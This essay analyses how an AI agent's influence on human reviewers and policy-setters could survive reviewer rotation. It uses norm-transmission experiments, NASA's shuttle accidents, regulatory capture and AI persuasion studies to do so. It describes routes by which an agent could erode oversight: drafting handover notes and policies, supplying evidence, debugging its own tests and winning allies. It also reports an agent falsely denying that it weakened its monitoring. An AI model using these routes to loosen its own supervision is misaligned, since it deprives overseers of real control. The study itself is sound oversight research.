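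The newcomers at first went along with the plants, and later newcomers went along with the earlier newcomers, but the estimates fell. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that clear traces of the planted norm lasted about four or five generations after the last plant left. The groups had two to four members, so the norm outlived at least one complete change of membership.

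Jacobs and Campbell had thought that their strongest conditions might create a false norm that never faded, but adding planted participants made little clear difference. They suggested that each newcomer gave slightly lower estimates than the veterans, a little closer to what he or she actually saw, and that these small departures added up. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) quotes their conclusion that social influence alone cannot hold an arbitrary tradition in place against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". If approval norms behave the same way, an arbitrary one will eventually fade as long as the company keeps rotating its reviewers.

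MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that the planted norm had faded because it was so odd. People who judge the light freely give estimates that range over about 7 inches, but the estimates of the confederates in the 1961 study never varied by more than one inch. Those estimates were also about four times too high for a small room where participants sat only 8 feet from the light. MacNeil and Sherif predicted that a more believable norm would last longer.

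### Eleven generations in the dark

MacNeil and Sherif seated boys aged 16 to 19 in groups of four, 16 feet from the light, and told them that military and space programmes needed to know how accurately people could judge such movement. In each generation, every member called out 30 estimates. One member then left during a five-minute break, and a newcomer took his place.

The natural version had no plants, and estimates averaged 4.75 inches over eight generations. In the moderate version, three plants gave estimates between 9 and 15 inches, most often 12. In the extreme version, the plants gave estimates between 15 and 21 inches, most often 18. One plant left after each of the first three generations, and eight generations without plants followed.

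| Generation | Moderate norm: average estimate | Within the plants' range | Extreme norm: average estimate | Within the plants' range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last with a plant | 11.8 inches | 97% | 16.9 inches | 79% |
| 1st without plants | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| 2nd | 10.6 | 83% | 13.1 | 28% |
| 4th | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| 6th | 8.2 | 37% | 7.0 | 1% |
| 8th | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

MacNeil and Sherif say only that an experienced member left, but if it was always the longest-serving one, nobody in the fourth generation without plants had met one. In that generation, 72% of the estimates still fell within the moderate norm, compared with 5% for the extreme one.

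Those percentages understate how much of the extreme norm survived. An average of 8.2 inches is well outside the range of 15 to 21, but it is still 3.45 inches above the natural average. The last generation with a plant had been 12.15 inches above the natural average, so more than a quarter of the shift remained. In the moderate version, the shift had shrunk from 7.05 inches to 5.15, so nearly three quarters remained. The plants who exaggerated less therefore left the larger distortion, both in inches and as a proportion of the original shift.

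MacNeil and Sherif ran each version with only two groups, or about 22 ordinary participants. One stubborn boy could noticeably change a group's average. The gap between the two norms is large and their statistical tests support it, but the estimates of how fast the norms decayed are rough.

The boys may also have been polite rather than persuaded. Hood and Sherif (1962), in *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus*, recall that in the original studies of this illusion, people who had judged the light with others kept to the group's range in later judgments. This suggests that the group had changed their judgment as well as what they said. The difference may not matter much for a successor, since H hears what E, F and G approve but not what they privately think.

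A more serious limit is that the light doesn't actually move, so there is no correct answer to find. People rely on one another more when they can see less for themselves, and a dark room is close to an extreme case. A storage request comes with facts that H could look up. But a reviewer who has ninety seconds and cannot tell whether a clean-up needs administrator rights is probably closer to the boys in the dark room than to someone checking a sum.

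### Norms that save effort

Whether a norm lasts depends a good deal on how much effort it takes to follow. MacNeil and Sherif describe an experiment in which Weick and Gilfillan (1971) gave groups of three a target number. Each member silently offered a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to the target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters assigned each group either an easy procedure or a complicated one, then replaced one member per generation for 11 generations, explaining the procedure to every newcomer. Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to something easier by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy one kept it to the end, although other procedures were just as easy.

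Approving a routine request at a glance is easier than asking about it every time. If the same pattern holds among overseers, newcomers will keep a habit of quick approval and gradually lose a habit of questioning, even when a handover note explains both equally well. Rotation would then weaken the norm it is supposed to protect. The parallel is imperfect, because the complicated procedures in the experiment brought the players no benefit, whereas questions sometimes catch a bad request.

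Newcomers drop a poor norm sooner when they can see that it leaves them worse off. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004), groups of four repeatedly chose between red and blue word puzzles, which took about a minute each. A red puzzle paid each member 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but came with a compulsory wait. With a three-minute wait, blue earned only about 6 cents a minute, and all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With a one-minute wait, blue earned about 12.5 cents a minute, only slightly more than red, and the groups' preferences drifted. Mesoudi and Whiten note that veterans taught newcomers the better choice using both accurate and inaccurate claims about the payoffs. A team can therefore pass on a sensible habit with a wrong explanation, which will not help when circumstances change.

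Caldwell and Eve tested what happens when people cannot predict the result of trying something new. They asked 100 people, in 20 chains of five, to build the tallest possible tower from dry spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person first saw photographs of the two previous towers in the chain. At the start of each chain, the photographs showed one of two designs that the experimenters had built. The experimenters told half of the participants that their tower would have to survive five minutes of structural tests before anyone measured it, but the experimenter actually just sat next to it.

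The last three people in each chain never saw the original photographs. Those who expected the tests still copied an average of 2.2 of the design's 4 distinctive features, compared with about 1.3 among those who did not. The second group's towers were no closer to the original design than to the alternative. Caldwell and Eve left out two chains whose participants seemed not to believe in the tests, but including them did not change which results were significant. Overseers are usually in the same position as the group that expected the tests. If H refuses a harmless request, the delay is obvious, but nobody can tell H how much damage an extra question would have prevented, so copying the previous reviewers looks like the safe choice.

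Two other findings suggest that the dark-room figures understate what would happen in a company. In 1977 Zucker repeated the 1961 experiment with instructions that presented the group as part of an organisation, and Mesoudi and Whiten report that the norm passed on more faithfully. *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory* (Scott, 1987) describes the same laboratory work as showing that people conform more steadily to someone who seems to hold an official position. E is H's senior colleague and has a job title, whereas the boys were strangers to one another.

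In *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games*, Schotter and Sopher (2000) had successive pairs of players choose between two options. Both players earned money only if they chose the same option, but each did better under a different one. When players received advice from their predecessors, the pairs settled into conventions that lasted for long stretches. When they saw only the record of earlier choices and payoffs, their choices kept fluctuating. So a remark from E that storage requests are "always fine" may pass on the norm better than the log of several hundred approvals. However, the players had to agree to earn money, whereas two reviewers can disagree and still do their jobs well.

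### A strategy that people learned from machines

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a good norm that, unlike the earlier ones, came from a machine.

Participants moved through a network of linked nodes in ten steps, and each link added or subtracted points. A player who always took the best available link could earn at most 2,000 points. The links worth 400 lay behind three links that each subtracted 50, so a player who accepted the three losses could earn 7 × 400 − 150 = 2,650 points. People dislike losses and rarely found this route. A simple learning program found it within minutes, after practising on about a thousand networks in the time a person took to complete six.

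The experiment had 1,155 participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, the program took three of the eight places in the first generation and none after that. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's solutions. The players knew that some of their predecessors might be machines, but not which ones.

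In nine of the 15 populations that started with machines, people in every later generation used the machines' strategy. In the other six, the strategy reached the next generation but later disappeared. In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered it, and four others learned it from them.

The strategy spread mainly because people learned from models that were visibly successful. Among the first people to choose a model to learn from, 90% picked a machine, evidently because of its score. In Brinkmann and colleagues' computer simulation of the process, the machines' effect on the last generation vanished if learners chose their models at random. The players did more than mimic, since they applied the strategy to networks they had never seen, and 30–50% in each generation could put it into words.

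By the last generation, a chain of learners linked every player in these 15 populations to a machine, yet six of the populations had lost the strategy. Likewise, tracing a reviewer's training back to a predecessor whom the AI had won over would not show that the AI's influence had reached the reviewer.

The fading gives a second estimate of carry-over. Populations with machines scored about 405 points more than the others in the first generation of learners and 229 more in the fourth, so 57% of the advantage remained after three complete replacements, or about 83% per replacement. This estimate is uncertain because the fourth-generation difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 72 and 407, and some of the narrowing may come from improvement in the populations without machines.

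The strategy was worth keeping, so the experiment provides little evidence about harmful influence. It does suggest that the outcome depends on which results people can see. If the storage team's dashboard shows how fast each reviewer clears the queue, and missed dangers are rarely discovered, the fastest approver will look like the best person to learn from. In the experiment, the score measured exactly what the players were supposed to achieve, which a reviewer's visible record usually doesn't do.

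### Challenger and Columbia

The best-known field case of normalisation of deviance is NASA's space shuttle, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found such damage after the second flight, in 1981. They studied it and, because the shuttle had come back safely, judged it acceptable. More flights returned safely with damaged rings, and each one seemed to confirm the judgment. The day before the launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer warned that the rings might not seal in the cold. Managers decided to go ahead. A joint failed, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

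Vaughan found that people had largely followed the rules. They had documented, analysed and formally accepted each departure from the design, so the next group of decision-makers received it as established engineering. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe the general mechanism, in which an organisation becomes more likely to use a routine after associating it with success.

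Columbia's accident had a different physical cause. Under the design requirements, the external fuel tank was not supposed to shed debris that could damage the orbiter, but insulating foam had been coming off and hitting it since the first flight in 1981. NASA came to treat foam strikes as damage to repair between flights. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch, and on 1 February the shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth, again killing seven people. The investigating board found strong similarities to the Challenger accident and concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of that disaster.

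NASA is partly a case of a norm that outlasted the people who set it. The tolerance for foam lasted 22 years, while other managers took over the programme. But managers in 2003 cannot have inherited the tolerance for damaged rings, because NASA had redesigned the joint after 1986. A situation that kept producing the same kind of judgment better explains the resemblance between the two accidents. The schedule was tight, a long run of flights had returned safely, and the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to stop. Replacing people does little about either an inherited norm or a situation that keeps producing the same judgment, but the two need different remedies, and the lessons of the first accident evidently did not prevent the second.

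Two disasters also make a biased sample. Engineers in many organisations accept small anomalies that never hurt anyone, and nobody writes books about them.

### How much influence builds up

Inherited influence and newly created influence can both go into one short model. Let e(n) be the shift in a team's judgment at the end of term n, for instance the number of minutes beyond the original standard that the team will approve without a question. A share c of the shift, the carry-over, survives when new people replace the team. During the next term, the AI and the situation around it add new influence, u. Then

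e(n+1) = c × e(n) + u

A term here means the time it takes to replace the whole team, which is one year for the four storage reviewers. If the team starts with no shift, it has a shift of u after one term, u + cu after two, and u + cu + c²u after three. Each addition is smaller than the last, provided that c is below 1, and the total approaches a level at which the loss at each turnover equals the new influence. Setting e = c × e + u gives that level:

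u / (1 − c)

MacNeil and Sherif's averages give rough values for c. Newcomers replaced all four members of the group between the last generation with a plant and the fourth generation without one.

- For the moderate norm, c = (9.9 − 4.75) / (11.8 − 4.75) = 0.73, so the shift eventually reaches 3.7u.
- For the extreme norm, c = (8.2 − 4.75) / (16.9 − 4.75) = 0.28, so it reaches 1.4u.

Suppose that each term adds 10 minutes to the access that the team will approve without asking.

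| Carry-over | After 1 term | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing survives) | 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.28 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.73 | 10 | 17 | 23 | 29 | 37 |
| 1 (everything survives) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | No limit |

Rotation caps the shift in every row except the last, but the cap can be much higher than the first year suggests. If a company measured its reviewers after one term, found them 10 minutes too generous and judged this tolerable, a carry-over of 0.73 would eventually make the shift nearly four times as large.

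The value of c is the least certain part of this estimate. When newcomers replaced the whole group a second time, between the fourth and eighth generations without plants, about 0.50 of the shift survived in both versions, which would give a long-run shift of 2u. Depending on which four consecutive replacements are used, c ranges from 0.50 to 0.80 for the moderate norm, giving a long-run shift of 2u to 5u, and from 0.26 to 0.51 for the extreme norm, giving 1.4u to 2u. Small changes in c affect the result much more when c is high, so the 83% figure from the machine experiment, which is itself uncertain, would imply nearly 6u.

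These values also describe only what people pick up from one another. MacNeil and Sherif contrast two real customs. Enlisted men in the US Army used to address officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"), but the custom disappeared within about a year when civilians flooded into the army during the Second World War. English spelling, which is at least as arbitrary, has survived for centuries. One notable reason for the difference is that dictionaries preserve spelling. A standing permission in a team's shared settings file likewise has a carry-over of 1 until somebody deletes it.

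The model simplifies how real teams work. It adds a fixed amount to the standard each term, so it does not capture growth by a percentage, which compounds. It also does not distinguish deserved shifts from undeserved ones, so it can estimate how long a changed judgment will last but not whether it should be reversed.

### Why small shifts survive better

The difference between c values of 0.73 and 0.28 suggests that newcomers treated the gap between the group's norm and their own impression differently for the two norms. If they had closed a fixed share of the gap, c would be the same for both.

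MacNeil and Sherif's explanation is that people accept a norm if it is close to what they would have settled on by themselves. A boy who sees the light move 6 inches and hears the others say 10 can put this down to ordinary disagreement. If they say 17, he has reason to wonder why. H would probably react the same way. If H would have expected a clean-up to need 60 minutes of access, H would accept the team approving 75 but ask why if it approved eight hours.

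The later generations only partly support this explanation. As it predicts, the extreme norm's carry-over rose from 0.28 to 0.51 as its shift got smaller. But the moderate norm's carry-over fell from 0.73 to 0.50, even though its shift was also shrinking. About two thirds of that fall happened between the fifth and sixth generations, and with only two groups, one or two independent-minded newcomers could have caused it.

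If the explanation is right, newcomers offer some protection against a standard that creeps upwards in small steps. Veterans may never notice the change, because they compare each request with the last one they approved. A newcomer compares the team's standard with an outside impression, and is more likely to object when the total gap is wider. Carry-over should therefore fall as the shift grows. This works only if the newcomer arrives with an impression that the agent did not supply.

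### An influencer that never leaves

In the dark room, new influence (u) stopped when the last plant left. Under the model, any norm with a carry-over (c) below 1 fades once u is zero, and both norms were fading. When overseers rotate, the AI agent stays, so u remains above zero and the shift settles at u / (1 − c) instead of vanishing.

Fewer estimates fell within the norm once the last plant had left. While one plant was still calling out estimates alongside three ordinary members, 79% of all estimates were within the extreme norm. This fell to 63% in the next generation, without him, and to 28% in the one after that. Under the moderate norm, the share fell from 97% to 91% and then to 83% over the same generations.

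In the model, holding the moderate norm steady would have taken 1.9 inches of new influence per complete turnover, to replace what would otherwise have been lost. The extreme norm would have taken 8.7 inches. A modest distortion therefore fades more slowly and takes less new influence to maintain. The approval fatigue that Anthropic measured among its testers could supply some of that influence every term, even if the agent persuaded nobody.

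This is an inference, because the generations with a plant were also the earliest ones, and the norm may have been strong simply because it was new. A direct test would keep one plant in the group for all eleven generations, which MacNeil and Sherif did not do. An agent may also have less influence than a plant, because H knows that the agent is the party under review and can discount what it writes, whereas the boys took the plant for one of themselves. But the agent gives reasons, which may make it more persuasive than a plant who could only call out a number.

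The laboratory norms faded because every newcomer could look at the light. Each boy formed his own impression without help from the plants, and these impressions pulled the group's estimates back towards 4.75 inches. H cannot observe the storage system in the same way. H's first impression of what a clean-up requires comes largely from the agent's requests, so the judgment that ought to correct the team's norm may already be biased towards the agent's view. The model includes this effect in u, so the shift could begin again even if a company replaced all four reviewers on the same day.

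## Influence on the people who write the oversight rules

The head of infrastructure decides how long reviewers serve, which requests reach them and who writes their handover notes, and the head is not replaced on a schedule. An agent that influences the head can therefore affect every later reviewer, even those it never persuades of anything.

The formula for the long-run shift, u / (1 − c), shows roughly how much the head's decisions matter. Suppose the agent and its surroundings add 10 minutes a year to the access that reviewers approve without asking, and half the shift survives a complete change of team.

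| Rules set by the head | New influence per term (u) | Carry-over (c) | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year terms, reviewers write their own notes | 10 minutes | 0.50 | 20 minutes |
| Two-year terms, reviewers write their own notes | 20 | 0.50 | 40 |
| One-year terms, the agent drafts the notes | 10 | 0.73 | 37 |
| Two-year terms, the agent drafts the notes | 20 | 0.73 | 74 |

Both carry-over values come from the dark-room experiments. Nobody has measured how much an AI-drafted note raises carry-over, so the lower half of the table is only an illustration.

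The head can also exempt requests from review. If all four reviewers matched D, each with 80 requests for administrator rights and nine refusals a year, exempting these requests would end 320 reviews a year, including 36 that used to end in a refusal.

People who set oversight policy can come under an AI system's influence by asking it for drafts, relying on evidence it produces, listening to people who like it, or making an existing habit official. None of this requires the system to campaign for a change in how its overseers rotate, and no system is known to have done so.

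### Advice and drafts

Governments have begun to draft rules with AI. In early 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* quotes the department's top lawyer as saying the department doesn't need perfect rules and just wants "good enough". According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that can draft documents and identify regulations to repeal. Choosing which regulations to repeal is much closer to setting policy than drafting their wording is.

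A language model has no obvious stake in an aviation rule. These cases show how far officials are willing to delegate drafting, and nothing suggests that an AI has slanted a rule in its own favour.

Experiments on writing show how a draft could influence the person who signs it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

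Later work suggests why writers don't resist. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people about writing with AI and traces the ideas in 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of the work and displaced some of the writers' own thinking. The writers did not notice the AI's influence. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

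Suppose the head asks the agent for a shorter approval policy. The agent's draft sorts actions into six classes and puts storage rights in the one that needs no review. The head moves another class, tightens two time limits and signs. The head has made real decisions, but only about a list the agent drew up, and may never have considered whether storage rights should need review.

The comparison has limits. People probably care less about a post for an online study than a manager does about an access policy, and Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistant one-sided. An ordinary model might not favour looser supervision. It might even draft stricter rules than the head would, since cautious rules are easy to write.

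### Evidence that the overseen system supplies

The head needs evidence of whether the rules work, such as test results, incident summaries or figures on delays. If the agent produces this evidence, it can influence the rules without recommending anything.

Banking provides a warning. Regulators used to set a bank's minimum capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses, with fairly rigid ratios. From 1996 they increasingly let banks calculate their risks with their own models. Hakenes and Schnabel (2013), in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, note that this allowed some banks to reduce their capital to as little as 2% of their assets, before any adjustment for risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission made a similar concession to the big investment banks in return for new powers of oversight, which it hardly used, as Kwak (2014) recounts in *Cultural Capture and the Financial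 Crisis*.

AI developers face a version of this problem because a model is often the quickest tool for fixing its own tests. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a safety report released with the model) that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the model's own evaluation software and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own measurements, but did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6.

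When a model debugs the tests used to evaluate it, the results can become too favourable even if the model doesn't intend this. Anyone debugging tests tends to start with the failures. Fixing the faulty tests among them lowers the failure count, while faulty tests that the model wrongly passed go unnoticed. Human engineers do this too, but the tests they debug aren't usually used to evaluate them.

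Incident summaries are more open to the agent's influence, because the agent may be the only witness. An OpenAI agent, for example, falsely denied weakening its monitoring, and a policy-setter who relied on its account would not have known to consider that incident.

The amount of evidence can matter as much as its slant. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens when US agencies write rules. The law requires an agency to consider everything interested parties submit, but sets almost no limit on how much they may send. Industry groups can afford to send technical comments, follow-up memos and petitions for years. Public interest groups have to read all of this to keep up, and many run out of money or expertise and drop out. The agency's record then comes mostly from industry, which can also threaten to sue. Wagner suggests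 even staff who believe in the agency's mission may be relieved to let industry write the rule.

She calls this information capture. The regulated party can exhaust its opponents without convincing them, so capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist. It can also happen when the dominant party is not trying to manipulate anyone.

An agent can create the same imbalance with little effort. If it writes a 60-page analysis of what each approval rule costs the company, a security officer who disagrees needs two hours just to read it at two minutes a page, and the agent may send a new version the next morning.

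However, the company is in a better position than Wagner's agencies, since no law obliges the head to read everything. The head could limit the length of submissions, as courts do with briefs. Unlike an environmental group in 2010, the security officer could also have a different AI model search the analysis for errors, which would reduce the work of disagreeing.

### Arguments too complicated to question

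Hakenes and Schnabel propose instead that regulators gave way to banks because they did not want to admit they couldn't follow the argument. Their mathematical model starts with a regulator who understands everything. A bank is equally likely to be good or bad, and the regulator wants to tighten the rules only for bad ones.

The bank can search for an argument against tighter rules, paying a cost for each argument it examines. In the paper's numerical example, 80% of the arguments that a good bank finds are favourable to it, compared with 20% for a bad bank. Either kind can discard the unfavourable ones and show the regulator only a favourable one. To make this harder, the regulator accepts only arguments above a minimum complexity. If S is the most complex argument the bank can produce and k is the regulator's minimum, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that any one argument is usable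 is

p × (S − k)

where p is the favourable share. With S at 0.7 and k at 0.432, the example works out as follows.

| | Good bank | Bad bank |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that favour the bank | 80% | 20% |
| Average number examined to find a usable one | 5 | 19 |
| Banks for which the search is worth its cost | 99% | 66% |

An argument is therefore weak evidence that the bank is good. It raises the probability from 50% to 60%, which in this example is just enough for the regulator to leave the rules alone.

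The model then adds a less expert regulator, who cannot follow many of the arguments that meet the standard. Admitting this would damage the regulator's reputation and future salary, so the regulator approves. This happens more often with more sophisticated banks.

AI makes arguments easier to find. By the same formulas, if finding each one took a tenth of the effort and the regulator kept the same standard, practically every bad bank would find a usable argument. Seeing an argument would then leave the probability at 50%. To restore it to 60%, the regulator would have to raise the minimum complexity from 0.43 to 0.67, almost the limit of what the bank can produce. An expert could still judge such arguments, but the less expert regulator would understand very few of them.

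The head of infrastructure has some of the same worries. A manager whose authority rests on technical knowledge may not want to tell a meeting that the agent's case for exempting storage rights made no sense. The pressure is much weaker in private, because the head can ask an AI to explain the same point ten times without losing face. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simpler regulation as one response. A fixed 60-minute limit on access may be crude, but everyone in the meeting can understand it.

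### Colleagues and users who take its side

The head will often hear the case for looser rules from a person such as E, who has worked with the agent for a year and finds the approval queue tedious. The head hired E and has good reason to listen.

Cultural capture, as Kwak describes it, depends on who delivers the message. Much of his evidence that shared identity and status sway people comes from experiments outside regulation. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another, people offered more money to "stars" of a trivia quiz, even though the experimenters had awarded the stars almost arbitrarily.

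Status also carries over from one subject to another. Kwak mentions a culture in which people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs, although hunting turtles has little to do with politics. Similarly, an agent that repairs storage faults nobody else can diagnose might gain influence on decisions about how closely to supervise storage. Its skill is relevant to the technical part of those decisions but isn't evidence of how far to trust the agent.

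Cultural capture is hard to prove. In 2003 the main US regulator of national banks proposed rules to exempt those banks from more state laws, and received over 2,700 letters. Most of the individually written letters opposed the rules, but the regulator kept the main part of its proposal. Kwak sees a pattern of favouring the banks in decisions like this one, but he accepts that there were plausible arguments for deregulation at the time and that a belief can have several causes. It would be hard to show that E's friendliness towards the agent had changed the head's mind for the same reasons.

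The clearest example of people taking an AI model's side came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

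There is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised the campaign, and the decision was about which product to offer, not how to oversee it. The users also had a reasonable complaint, since OpenAI had withdrawn without warning something they relied on. Still, a model's users got its developer to reverse a decision about the model. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery, and OpenAI had withdrawn one update in April 2025 because it made the model too sycophantic. If training on people's approval makes a model more likeable, it may also lead users to defend the model, even if nobody intended that.

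### Making a habit official

People who set policy may also turn what reviewers already do into a rule. This is often sensible, because a rule doesn't protect anyone if everybody ignores it. Anthropic's switch to auto mode partly made official its users' habit of approving actions almost automatically, but the company had also tested the replacement on dangerous commands.

The head of infrastructure has only the log. Suppose the company exempts any kind of request that has gone six months without a refusal. If D's refusals of administrator rights all came in the first half of the year, requests for those rights now qualify for the exemption, even if the refusals ended only because D stopped asking questions.

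If D stopped because of the agent, then the agent's influence on D has also reached the head, through D's record. Under the exemption, nobody reviews the requests, so nobody can refuse one, and only an accident or a deliberate check would show that the head had made a mistake.

### How far a conversation can move someone

Recent experiments give some idea of how much an AI could change a policy-setter's mind by argument alone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. A month later, the researchers followed up with people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36–42% of the effect on their views remained.

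A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so the message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect or slightly more. A head who reads the agent's memo but never discusses it with the agent may therefore avoid less of its influence than it seems.

Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to focus on information. But the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

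Experiments on elections found smaller shifts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model moved them 2–3 points towards its candidate on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift remained after a month. On a less familiar question, whether Massachusetts should legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts exceeded 10 points. Most heads of infrastructure have probably thought less about reviewers' terms than voters have about Trump, so the effect on them may be closer to the larger figure. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the AI persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to.

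For a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to prepare and to win. In written conversations about British policy, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

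The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very poor at telling which partners had given them false information. This resembles Wagner's account of rulemaking, in which the side that can supply more material gains an advantage, whatever the quality of the material.

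When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fading is less reassuring if the head of infrastructure signs a new policy in the week after the conversation. The policy stays in force after the head's opinion has drifted back, and nobody may think to ask whether the head would still sign it.

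In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that AI could raise the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on actions. Experiments that measure only opinions could therefore overestimate or underestimate AI's influence on what a policy-setter will sign.

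None of these experiments tested officials or managers deciding on rules they were responsible for. Knowing more about an issue seems to reduce the AI's advantage a little. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The models were also told to persuade people, which an infrastructure agent normally isn't.

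On the other hand, the participants were talking to a stranger, while the head has a year of experience with the agent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a record of helpful advice made an AI adviser more persuasive but had no such effect for a human adviser. Whether the advice was true affected its persuasiveness most clearly when the adviser was human. Knowing that the adviser was an AI offered little protection, since the AI still persuaded 69% of the people who correctly identified it. If this applies to managers, a year of good storage advice could lead the head to trust the agent on oversight more than the evidence justifies.

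Suspicion reduces a model's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that warning people about a model's possible bias made it 28% less persuasive. The model was arguing for the consensus view among academic economists, so the warning probably also made people less receptive to good advice.

### Asking a model about its own rules

The agent sees every request, including those that reviewers never think about again. It may be the first to notice that two rules conflict, or that reviewers must approve a harmless step 30 times a day while a risky one goes through unseen. A head who refuses to ask the agent loses this information, and the agent can still influence the head through the notes, the logs and E.

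Some developers ask their models for their views. Anthropic sought comments from Claude models on the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how it wants them to think and behave. In November 2025 it had committed to interviewing models before retiring them and recording their preferences, without promising to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 requested a standard procedure for such interviews and more support for users who had come to value a model facing retirement, and Anthropic acted on both requests. Anthropic consults its models partly because they might have interests that matter morally, which would justify asking them even if their answers were of no practical use.

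Economic theory gives some support to letting an AI influence the people who write its oversight rules. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai models an industry that can shift a regulator's preferences, partly by producing information that the regulator needs. The industry has a reason to produce more information if doing so might gain it influence, so making the regulator immune to capture can leave the public with worse-informed rules. This argument is weaker for an AI agent, because the head can usually get information from it by asking.

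If a developer trains a model on a set of rules and then asks whether it approves of them, a "yes" may only show that the training worked. An objection is more informative because it goes against the training, though it still needs checking. Similarly, a suggestion that would restrict the agent, such as making its access expire automatically, deserves less suspicion than one that would give it more freedom.

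Consultation becomes capture when the head's decision no longer serves the company's purpose for having reviewers. This can happen even with good intentions if the agent's account is the only one available. The head can still follow the agent's advice, but capture is less likely if the head writes down what review is meant to prevent before asking, keeps the advice on file under the agent's name, and checks the agent's factual claims against records the agent did not write. A successor can then see which parts of a rule came from the agent and whether the reasons for them still hold.

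Suppose the agent recommends that reviewers serve for two years instead of one, and cites figures showing that they approve requests twice as fast in their second year. Even if the figures are accurate, drift could explain them as well as learning could. Experienced reviewers may well make fewer mistakes, but to find out, the head would need to know how many bad requests reviewers catch in their first and second years.

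## Continuity against independence when overseers change

Whether reviewers should serve for one year or two depends on how much protection the company loses when an experienced reviewer leaves and how much capture builds up while one stays. A successor who inherits everything the previous reviewer knew starts well informed but may also inherit their blind spots. Without that knowledge, a successor is more independent but not very good at the job for the first few weeks or months.

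### What H needs from D

H needs some of what D learned to oversee storage competently. Almost anything D passes on could also influence H, though some items have much more influence than others.

| What D could pass on | Example | How it could mislead H |
|---|---|---|
| An open risk | The agent still holds administrator rights from an unfinished clean-up | H may assume there are no other open risks |
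| A known fault | The agent underestimates how much a clean-up will delete if the backups are compressed | H may trust its other estimates |
| The reason for a refusal | D refused access to an archive because no second copy existed | H may go on refusing after somebody has made a copy |
| The reason for an approval | The rights were safe to grant because the agent gives them back | H may stop checking that it does |
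| A general opinion | The agent is careful with storage | H has nothing specific to check, and the opinion affects every request |

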